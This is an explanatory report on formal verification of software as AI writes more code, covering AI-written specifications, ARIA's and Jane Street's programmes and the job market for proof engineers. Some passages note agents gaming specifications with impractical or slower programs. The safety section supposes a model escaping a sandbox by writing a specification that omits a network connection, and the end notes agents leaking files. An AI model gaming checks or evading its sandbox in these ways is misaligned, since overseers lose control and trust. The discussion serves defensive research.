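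Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, found the error with an automatic test that needs no program, only examples of correct answers. The test alters a correct answer and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the input 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3, and the three sorting specifications do the following with four wrong answers:

| Wrong output | In order | In order, same length, same values | In order, same count of each value |
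|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 1, 3 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The test works only if someone supplies correct answers and the alterations resemble mistakes that programs really make. Without the third row, the two stricter specifications would look equally good.

Even the best of these specifications leaves out things a user would care about. A program could sort 20 different items by trying every arrangement until it finds the one in order. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ arrangements, so a computer that tries a billion per second could need 77 years. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes satisfy a specification with impractical programs like this, because two common sets of test tasks put no limit on running time. Ye and colleagues saw a milder version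 in five cases, where an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. Whether that matters depends on how the software will be used, so an engineer has to decide whether speed belongs in the specification.

### Specifications written by AI

AI systems can write both specifications and proofs, but so far they write specifications much less reliably. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 real problems that users had reported in Python software. Claude Opus 4.8's fixes passed hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. A second AI system then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the developers' fix. Fixes for only 58.2% of the problems also passed this check, so nearly a third of those that had passed the tests failed it. Some of those may have been acceptable, since the check rejects any difference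 in behaviour from the developers' fix, even where another behaviour would do.

When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, it resolved about 95% of the problems. Only part of this gain came from knowing which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88.2%. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one, resolving between 83.8% and 85.6% of the problems depending on the verification tool.

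Ma and colleagues then examined the model's specifications separately, and 56% passed. The most common fault was to describe some of the functions involved correctly and omit the others. In one of the 500 problems, a chart cut off part of a histogram. A good specification requires the chart's frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one. Without the second condition, an enormous frame around a tiny chart would qualify. But even a perfect specification of the frame doesn't help if the fix also requires changing a function it never mentions.

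AI systems also wrote the correct specifications in this experiment, but they had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. This suggests that a model can state a requirement precisely once it knows the answer. An engineer starting on a new problem has no fix to give it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the 56% is an estimate, since the auditors were also AI systems.

AI can help find some faulty specifications. Ye and colleagues let their agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. A specification that is too weak is harder to catch this way because it can be satisfied.

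### The work that remains for people

Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could reasonably want either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and a proof cannot show which one they meant.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, settles such questions by asking the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for an input for which their outputs differ and asks whether a particular output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The improvement is large, although the study was small and used short exercises.

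These developers wrote no logic. They only had to recognise the right answer, which a nurse could do for hospital software or a grid engineer for a control system. Some of the remaining human work may therefore go to people who know the application rather than to formal methods specialists. This approach gets harder for properties that no single example can show, such as "no sequence of messages ever reveals the password". For those, someone has to read a statement in logic and notice what is missing.

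The amount of human work also depends on how well people have already described the software. Internet protocols have detailed published standards, and an AI system called 3DGen used them to produce verified programs for reading 20 network formats. A lot of older software has no such document. Information about its intended behaviour is scattered across emails, bug reports and the memories of people who may have left, so an AI system working from the code alone can't tell which oddities are mistakes and which ones customers rely on.

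### Why demand could fall or rise

If AI agents can do proof engineering well, companies could need fewer proof engineers for each product. *RAIN* (2026) calls human proof engineering the main obstacle to verifying software with proof assistants, because developers have to understand the program, the proof assistant and the techniques that connect them. It presents an AI agent that follows much the same workflow as a human proof engineer.

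In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues the opposite about the market as a whole. He expects verification to become vastly cheaper and therefore mainstream. He also thinks that AI creates new demand for it, because companies can't carefully review all the code that AI systems write. If that code came with a proof, they could ignore it, as programmers now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He suspects that the main obstacle will soon be persuading people that formal methods have become practical.

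AI-written proofs could raise or lower the demand for specialists, depending on how many more verified products companies build. Suppose a verified product now takes ten months of a specialist's time, two for the specification and eight for the proofs. If AI makes the proofs ten times faster, the total falls to 2.8 months, and demand for specialists grows only if companies build more than about 3.6 times as many verified products. If the proofs took no human time, companies would have to build more than five times as many. That threshold can't go higher unless AI also takes over part of the specification work.

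These figures are invented, and the real split between specification and proof work varies widely. A compiler has a short specification, while a hospital system might need more work on the specification than on the proofs. But companies verify so little of their software that a fivefold increase would still leave most of it unverified. Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that the specification work won't disappear soon.

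### Jane Street's change of mind

In June 2026, Jane Street, a trading firm that writes most of its software in the functional language OCaml, announced that it was building a formal methods team in London and New York, after telling people for 25 years that it wasn't interested. It had considered verification too expensive even for its most critical software, except in special cases such as hardware design, and it cited the cost of seL4 as an example.

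The firm says AI agents make proofs both much easier to write and more useful. The agents' code tends to be overcomplicated and full of odd bugs, so the firm's programmers spend a lot of time checking it, and proofs could relieve them of some of that work. Proofs also give agents feedback, as a type checker already does by reporting mistakes before the program runs.

Jane Street still finds that models need human help with complex proofs. A programmer often knows why a system works but not how to express the reason in a form a proof assistant accepts. Models can do much of this translation, which lets more people use proof assistants. This partly supports the prediction of falling demand, because ordinary programmers at the firm may eventually do work that once required a specialist. For now, though, the firm is hiring specialists for a team it didn't have before.

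Few other companies are in Jane Street's position. It controls its own version of OCaml and can build proof techniques into the language, and its programmers complain when new type-system features arrive late. The cultural obstacle that Kleppmann describes is probably weaker there than almost anywhere else. Jane Street was still interviewing candidates when it made the announcement, so the announcement is evidence that the firm decided to hire, but not that the team has succeeded.

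### ARIA's teams of builders and attackers

In its May 2026 plan, ARIA starts from the same problem as Jane Street: AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. The plan aims for a small group of people to direct and audit the work of a much larger number of agents. ARIA wants tools that draw reviewers' attention to hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and proof software designed for many agents working in parallel. Building those tools is work for people who understand proof assistants.

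ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application. According to its call for proposals, strong teams are likely to combine security and systems engineering, formal methods and proof engineering, and experience of working with AI. The teams have to build security-critical software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear statement of the attacks it should withstand. AI has to be central to the work and enable proofs that would otherwise be infeasible.

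The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate organisation attacks every system they verify. Under HACMS, the programme that produced the verified helicopter, the attackers returned only after 16 months. Frequent attacks are a good way to find weak specifications, because an attacker need not respect the assumptions behind a proof. For example, a team that proves its program never misuses memory may learn after eight weeks that an attacker got in with a stolen password. It can then extend the specification before building anything else on it.

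ARIA also runs a service that helps applicants find partners with the skills they lack, which suggests that it doesn't expect many existing teams to have all the skills needed. The service makes it easier for a proof engineer without security experience to join. Jobs will be limited, because ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through this route and may reject every proposal in a given quarter. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

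Jane Street and ARIA both want more proof engineers, but they are a biased sample, because an employer that decides AI has made its proof engineer unnecessary has little reason to announce it. Their plans are better evidence of which skills are gaining value than of overall demand. Both expect specialists to work with AI agents, and ARIA also wants people who can build software for real use and understand how others might attack it. Someone whose main skill is completing routine proofs that someone else designed is in a weaker position, since AI did very similar work in Yao's ten-call run for about 15 cents per task. Automating this work could also make it harder to train new specialists, if students have learned to design large proofs partly by writing many small ones.

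### Funding verification against AI-enabled attacks

AI systems also help attackers find holes in software, and some philanthropic funders have asked how they could use formal methods as a defence. One option is to pay a few companies to have AI rewrite popular open-source programs with proofs. The money would be easy to spend, but the new programs might omit undocumented behaviour that users depend on.

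Formal methods researchers have proposed spending the money on people instead. Their ideas include an international verification fellowship like MATS, summer schools that teach verification researchers to work with AI agents, and two- or three-month online courses for working programmers. Funders could also send verification engineers to companies and city governments that want to secure a particular system. Attackers will target hospitals and banks in every country, and fellows who return home could spread the expertise well beyond a few rich universities.

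A course of two or three months would have made little sense when the strongest proofs required skills usually learned during a doctorate. It becomes plausible if AI writes the proofs and graduates of the course mainly judge whether a proved statement is worth having. But this judgment may be the hardest part to teach quickly, since even experts with far more than three months of experience called an incomplete specification "strong".

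Such programmes also need people to run them. Well-known professors can rarely leave their posts at short notice, and many formal methods researchers are sceptical of AI. A doctoral student may be free sooner but lack the contacts and authority to lead a large effort. More money doesn't quickly solve this shortage of leaders, so funders may get better results at first by retraining existing specialists than by starting with beginners.

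Other proposals would help each specialist get more done. Engineers could build shared libraries of specifications, so that nobody has to define again what a correct sorting function or login system does. Funders could also pay people to find bugs in proof checkers. These bugs become more dangerous when AI writes the proofs, because a model that tries thousands of variations might find a flaw that no human user would run into.

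### How verified software bears on the safety of AI systems

Verified software mainly protects the world around an AI system. A bank whose software has fewer security holes is safer from an attacker's AI model and from an agent that misbehaves without being told to, no matter who built the AI or how they trained it. That is an advantage over safety measures that each AI developer would have to adopt.

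Verification can also strengthen the software that confines an AI agent. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks they can reach. HACMS showed that a verified kernel can confine hostile software even when attackers fully control their partition. A similar proof for a sandbox could establish that an agent can reach the internet only through one monitored connection, provided that the hardware works as described and the engineers have configured everything correctly.

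The proof wouldn't cover what the agent does with the access it has. If an agent is allowed to send emails, a verified mail program will deliver its fraudulent messages as reliably as its honest ones. Proving that the software running a language model is correct also doesn't show that the model's answers are true or harmless, because the answers depend on billions of trained parameters for which nobody has a suitable specification.

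Lee and colleagues treat formal verification in a safety case as evidence for specified safety or containment properties, and they ask how closely the verified model matches the system in use. ARIA's plan raises the related problem of giving regulators and customers good reason to believe that a proof is about the software that is actually running. An engineer can help by recording the exact version the proof covers, but someone has to check again after every update.

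Relying on AI for the verification itself creates a further risk. The kernel protects against false proofs from an untrustworthy model, but not against a bad specification. A model trying to escape from a sandbox could write a specification that leaves out one network connection, then produce a valid proof that the sandbox meets it. The omission would look just like the accidental gaps that Ma and colleagues found in many AI-written specifications. ARIA lists this reliance on AI among its open questions and says that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. Reviewers of such specifications need to understand both logic and the ways an AI agent might escape, and few people have been trained in both.

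## Where the specialists work and what safety employers ask for in 2026

Even without the second requirement, people who know the logic are scarce, and the available counts are rough. In December 2025, Kleppmann estimated that "maybe a few hundred people in the world" can write proofs like seL4's, which he called a wild guess. That figure and the 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 could both be right, because the older one covers formal methods as a whole, including people who run model checkers and never write a long proof.

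### How much software a few hundred people could verify

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* contains a formula that shows how far such a workforce would go. Its starting point is seL4, rounded to 10,000 lines of code and 20 person-years. The limited data on existing proofs suggest that a proof grows with the square of its specification, and a specification grows about as fast as the code. Verifying $n$ lines then takes roughly

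$$20\left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \text{ person-years},$$

so twice the code needs four times the work.

SQLite, a database engine that runs on most smartphones, has 156,000 lines of code, which would take about 4,900 person-years of proof work. If "a few hundred" means 300, all of the world's proof engineers would need 16 years for this one program, or a little over a year and a half if AI made them ten times faster.

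The formula is based on a single project and probably overestimates the effort that large ones need. If engineers could divide SQLite into ten parts and verify each separately, each part would need about 49 person-years and the total would fall to 490, the same reduction as the tenfold help from AI. Xavier Leroy divided CompCert in this way, but programmers who never planned for a proof rarely write code that divides so cleanly. The formula also leaves out the work of writing the specification.

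A shortage of specialists doesn't by itself create jobs for them, because users often ignore verified software. miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, took ten years to develop, but most organisations still use OpenSSL, which is unverified. The two have different programming interfaces, so a company switching to miTLS would have to rewrite the programs that depend on OpenSSL.

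### Where verification specialists work

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) gives the broadest picture of the field's leading people. Garavel and colleagues listed 230 prominent experts, cut the list to 170 because space in the published volume was limited, and got answers from 130, including three Turing Award winners. A field with 230 prominent members probably has at least a few thousand in all, which fits the 2006 estimate better than a few hundred would. Garavel and colleagues didn't ask where anyone worked, to keep the answers anonymous, so the survey can't show how the experts divide between universities and companies.

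Universities train nearly all of these specialists and employ many of them. Half of the respondents thought universities gave too little attention to teaching formal methods, and only 7% thought the level was right. Two-thirds agreed that academics put too little effort into making their tools usable and robust. Many explained that researchers' careers depend on publishing new results, so they get little credit for maintaining tools.

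Chip makers have used formal methods for so long that some respondents saw virtually no gap there between research and practice. Cloud companies adopted them later. One respondent described how Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses formal methods to check the rules that decide who can reach a customer's computers. The check can catch configurations that leave a remote-login port open to attackers or block a service the customer needs. Amazon has a group for automated reasoning. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) lists a member of that group as a co-author, along with employees of ASML, which builds the machines that print computer chips, and CLEARSY, a French systems-engineering firm.

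Amazon also buys verification from outside. Galois, a US contractor, verified two algorithms in Amazon's cryptographic library, one that encrypts data and one that computes a short fingerprint of a file. According to *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), this took experienced proof engineers about nine person-months. A company that needs such work only occasionally has little reason to employ a permanent specialist, so contractors can offer steadier jobs than most of their customers.

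Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* compares the field's present infrastructure to a "guild craft", in which experts build one proof at a time and the results don't fit together. One of the field's main funders, DARPA (2023), planned a programme called PROVERS to let ordinary software developers and systems engineers use formal methods without much disruption to their work. Galois is developing tools for the same kind of user in a project called VERSE, because experts designed earlier tools for other experts. If these projects succeed, employers will meet some of the demand for verified software without hiring specialists.

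Sources disagree about how common formal methods are in aerospace. Atlas Computing calls them the de facto standard for showing that flight-critical software is safe, but cites a report from 1995. Kleppmann writes that engineers rarely use them in industry, even for aircraft and medical devices. Several of the 2020 respondents named aircraft as systems that people trust although their designers didn't use formal methods. Kleppmann is probably closer to right about everyday practice, though the respondents listed Airbus among the companies that use formal methods. For railways, they named Thales.

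Thales also verifies smart cards for government identity documents. One of its specialists says in the company's *Formal verification* that no competitor has reached EAL7, the highest level of an international security certificate. Such certificates create steady work because a customer can require one without understanding the proof behind it.

Blockchain companies have a more direct reason to pay, since a bug in their code can let a thief take money immediately and for good. Nethermind sells machine-checked proofs, but its *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* reports that thieves took roughly $128 million from the trading system Balancer in November 2025, although specialists had verified parts of it. About 80% of one year's losses came from causes such as stolen keys and deceived employees, which no proof about code would have prevented.

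The newest employers build AI systems that write proofs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay for philanthropic funders, names seven, including Axiom, Harmonic, Math Inc and Theorem. It describes them as more committed to AI than Galois or Amazon's group but perhaps less experienced. These companies may be the most natural place to look for people who know both proof assistants and language models, but they also compete with safety institutes to hire them.

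### What the experts thought was holding the field back

Garavel and colleagues gave their respondents a list of possible obstacles to wider use in industry and let them choose up to 12. Some of the answers were:

| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods have a steep learning curve | 63.8% |
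| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Formal methods cost too much, with no immediate added value | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |
| Formal methods focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |

The experts mostly blamed training and tools, and few thought the methods themselves were at fault. That is unsurprising from people who had spent their careers on formal methods, and software managers might have ranked cost much higher. One respondent suggested judging the field's impact by job offers, software licences and research contracts, and saw little of any of them.

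In the survey's introduction, Garavel and colleagues also describe an early move towards AI, writing that companies were giving new priorities to many engineers with expertise in formal methods, "especially in artificial intelligence". Their employers reassigned these engineers, so no safety institute had to recruit them. Nothing in the survey suggests that they went on to prove anything about AI.

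### Career advice since 2020

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers with a large social benefit, gave the first prominent encouragement to people who wanted to use verification skills for AI safety. In June 2020, its researcher Arden Koehler listed formal verification among promising ideas outside the organisation's main recommendations. She suggested that proof assistants might help solve part of the problem of making AI do what people want, or at least help with cybersecurity, but added that 80,000 Hours hadn't looked into the subject much.

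The career advice has hardly changed. 80,000 Hours' *Formal verification expert* labels the career "sometimes recommended — under-researched". The assessment is based on several interviews and at least half a day of reading, and it links to criticism of the idea. That is a reasonable basis for suggesting that someone investigate further, but a weak one for choosing a doctorate.

The most detailed criticism came from Quinn Dougherty's *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* (2021). Dougherty enjoyed working with proof assistants and wrote for other enthusiasts who had not yet committed to such a career. He estimated a probability of two-thirds to three-quarters that an expert in verification tools would be unable to help prevent an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival.

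His main reason was that no specification of safe behaviour existed. Researchers may one day write one that software can check, may manage only a description that no practical tool can handle, or may never manage one at all. Proof engineers are central only in the first case. Dougherty also read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues for "provably beneficial" AI, and found no clear task there for a verification expert. Russell sketches a theorem in which a machine very probably behaves almost as well as possible for humans, but doesn't explain how programmers would turn it into working, verified code.

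Dougherty's second reason was that some disasters don't depend on a single error. If many AI systems each push society slightly in a bad direction, making each one conform more exactly to its specification may not help. His third reason was that developers might ignore the specialists. He imagined a training method that is discovered in 2035 and that companies soon adopt. In his scenario, a specification good enough for verified versions appears only in 2043, when unverified ones already run much of the economy. The history of miTLS makes this third reason quite believable.

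The review holds up well on AI models themselves, because they still lack a specification. But Dougherty deliberately left out careers in information security, where ARIA now directs much of its money, and he wrote before AI systems could produce long proofs. His low probability estimate therefore shouldn't discourage someone who wants to verify the sandbox around an AI agent. He also allowed that verifying individual components might be critically important.

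In a reply to *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, someone who had worked on machine learning for verification before moving to AI alignment argued that most people who would be good at verification would be nearly as good at alignment research and should work on alignment directly. The argument depends on how easily the skills transfer. In another reply, a developer of testing tools argued more modestly that writing a safety property in code helps a team even without a proof, because a computer can search for cases that violate it and the team has to agree on what it wants. A verification specialist could do this for a machine-learning team right away.

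### What safety teams told MATS

MATS, a large fellowship, has twice asked employers what kinds of people they need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Jones, Kidd and colleagues, 2024), it conducted 31 anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. Jones and colleagues sorted people by how they work. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "connectors" develop new ideas that link theory to experiments, and "amplifiers" manage and communicate.

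The safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted iterators, preferably experienced ones with a strong machine-learning background, because the teams had planned more experiments than they could run. Nearly every role there required excellent software skills. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, while those with ten to 30 were more interested in amplifiers. Few employers wanted another connector unless that person had a strong record of original ideas. Jones and colleagues added that there were few openings for theoretical research not tied to current AI techniques.

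This is discouraging for a logician hoping to develop a new theory, but it reflects what existing teams want to add. One reader compared asking these teams to asking a company how many chief executives it needs. A team that runs experiments on language models will ask for more people to run experiments, even if the field would gain more from a team that does something else.

MATS Research followed up with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025 and presented the results as impressions, not statistics. The main shortage was now senior people who could supervise others. Organisations therefore looked for recruits who needed little supervision, and relied most on recommendations from trusted colleagues. One interviewee said that every professor calls their students brilliant, so an ordinary academic reference counted for little.

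Neither report mentions formal verification or probabilistic modelling. Employers might still hire specialists in these fields, since the categories describe ways of working and a fast proof engineer could count as an iterator. But the interviewees did name other technical skills, including machine learning, software engineering and navigating a large existing codebase.

One hopeful sign in the later interviews is that employers expected, within two to five years, to need fewer junior programmers and to put more value on people who can judge an AI system's work. They had code in mind, and found that experienced engineers notice badly designed AI code while beginners often accept it. Judging an AI-written specification takes similar suspicion, but the employers didn't make that connection themselves, so a proof engineer still has to persuade them of it.

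### Three advertisements

The advertisements by Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation show what employers ask for when they want verification skills. There are only three, all from small nonprofits that promote verified AI, so they don't show how often other safety employers look for these skills.

Even these employers wanted more than skill with proofs. The foundation advertised for a strong programmer who likes both mathematics and machine learning and enjoys working fairly independently. Effective Altruism's job board lists the same position as having "high autonomy", which suits a small organisation with few people to supervise a newcomer. In *AI safety technical research career review*, 80,000 Hours warns that software roles in safety research often require some background in machine learning.

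A verification specialist can get that background, but it takes time. Jones and colleagues estimated that iterators hired from outside AI safety can need six months or more of extra training, during which someone in mid-career may feel like a beginner again. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, law, policy and other professions, not specifically from verification, and the study looked for people making serious efforts to enter the field.

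### Why safety teams rarely ask for these skills

ARIA, AISI and others name verification or probabilistic methods in their research plans, but the employers MATS interviewed didn't mention them. The best-supported explanation is that these methods don't yet work on the models that safety teams study. A team leader with one vacancy and many experiments to run has good reason to hire someone who can start on them right away.

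This explanation applies less well to the software around the models, where verification does work. Part of the reason may be that MATS mainly asked about research teams. A company that wanted to verify a sandbox might give the task to its security engineers, whose vacancies wouldn't come up in such interviews.

AI companies can also benefit from specialists without employing them. Galois is organising a group of formal methods experts to write proof problems for testing AI models. The experts keep the problems private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The software that runs the tests is public, and AI companies can connect it to their own training systems. A proof engineer in this group may influence what many models learn while working for a contractor or a university.

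There is also fairly good evidence that safety teams' hiring practices disadvantage outsiders. If a recommendation from a trusted colleague matters most, candidates need to have worked with someone the team knows, and most verification researchers haven't. They publish at different conferences, and even the NSF's 2025 workshop didn't bring them together with the developers of the largest models. No one seems to have measured how many candidates this excludes. A fellowship or joint project gives newcomers a chance to work with someone the team knows, as it probably did for Martinez Suñé.

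Specialists have their own reasons for staying away. According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, many are sceptical of AI, and some of the most senior worry that poor AI-assisted work would damage their reputations. Professors may also have to give up tenure, which is hard to win back. The essay suggests that a funder ask what would persuade them and offer to arrange leave with their university, with a generous donation if necessary. This is one well-connected person's view of colleagues, so it is useful evidence about them but not about the field in general.

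Adam Chlipala, an MIT professor and one of the possible leaders the essay names, wrote in a reply that he already spends most of his research time on projects related to AI safety. He also bet that individual American research groups train more people well for this work than all AI safety fellowships combined. He wants funders to support such groups, so he isn't neutral, but a three-month fellowship can hardly replace a doctorate. Surveys of safety employers would miss specialists like him, who work on safety without having changed jobs.

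Different standards of proof are another obstacle, even for people willing to move. According to the essay, mathematicians usually want deep theorems from a few axioms, while security needs many shallow proofs about one system, often with a long list of assumptions. A brilliant mathematician may find such work dull or be bad at it. Safety research on language models is even further from mathematics, since a team may publish a result that holds in most of its experiments. Still, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has joined OpenAI to work on AI safety.

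Some people in AI safety also doubt the research aims, as Dougherty's probabilities and Hatfield-Dodds' criticism of guaranteed safe AI show. Dougherty and Hatfield-Dodds understand verification, so better publicity for the methods is unlikely to change their views, but successful use on a real AI system might.

The evidence on pay is much weaker. Without knowing what specialists earn at Amazon or Jane Street, nobody can tell how large a pay cut they would take to join either of the two nonprofits. Pay might explain why a small nonprofit struggles to fill a post, but it can't explain why teams at wealthy AI companies didn't ask for the skill. Location seems to matter even less in these cases, since neither the Beneficial AI Foundation nor ARIA's theory grants required anyone to move.

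Some of MATS's interviewees proposed a four-week work trial as a cheaper way to judge unfamiliar candidates, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. A candidate couldn't finish a proof like the one Galois wrote for Amazon in four weeks, but could examine a specification. One commenter on the funding essay thought a sandbox for AI agents would be easy to specify, and proposed that no program inside it can write to any file outside. A good proof engineer would soon point out that this rule still lets an agent read private files and send them over the internet.
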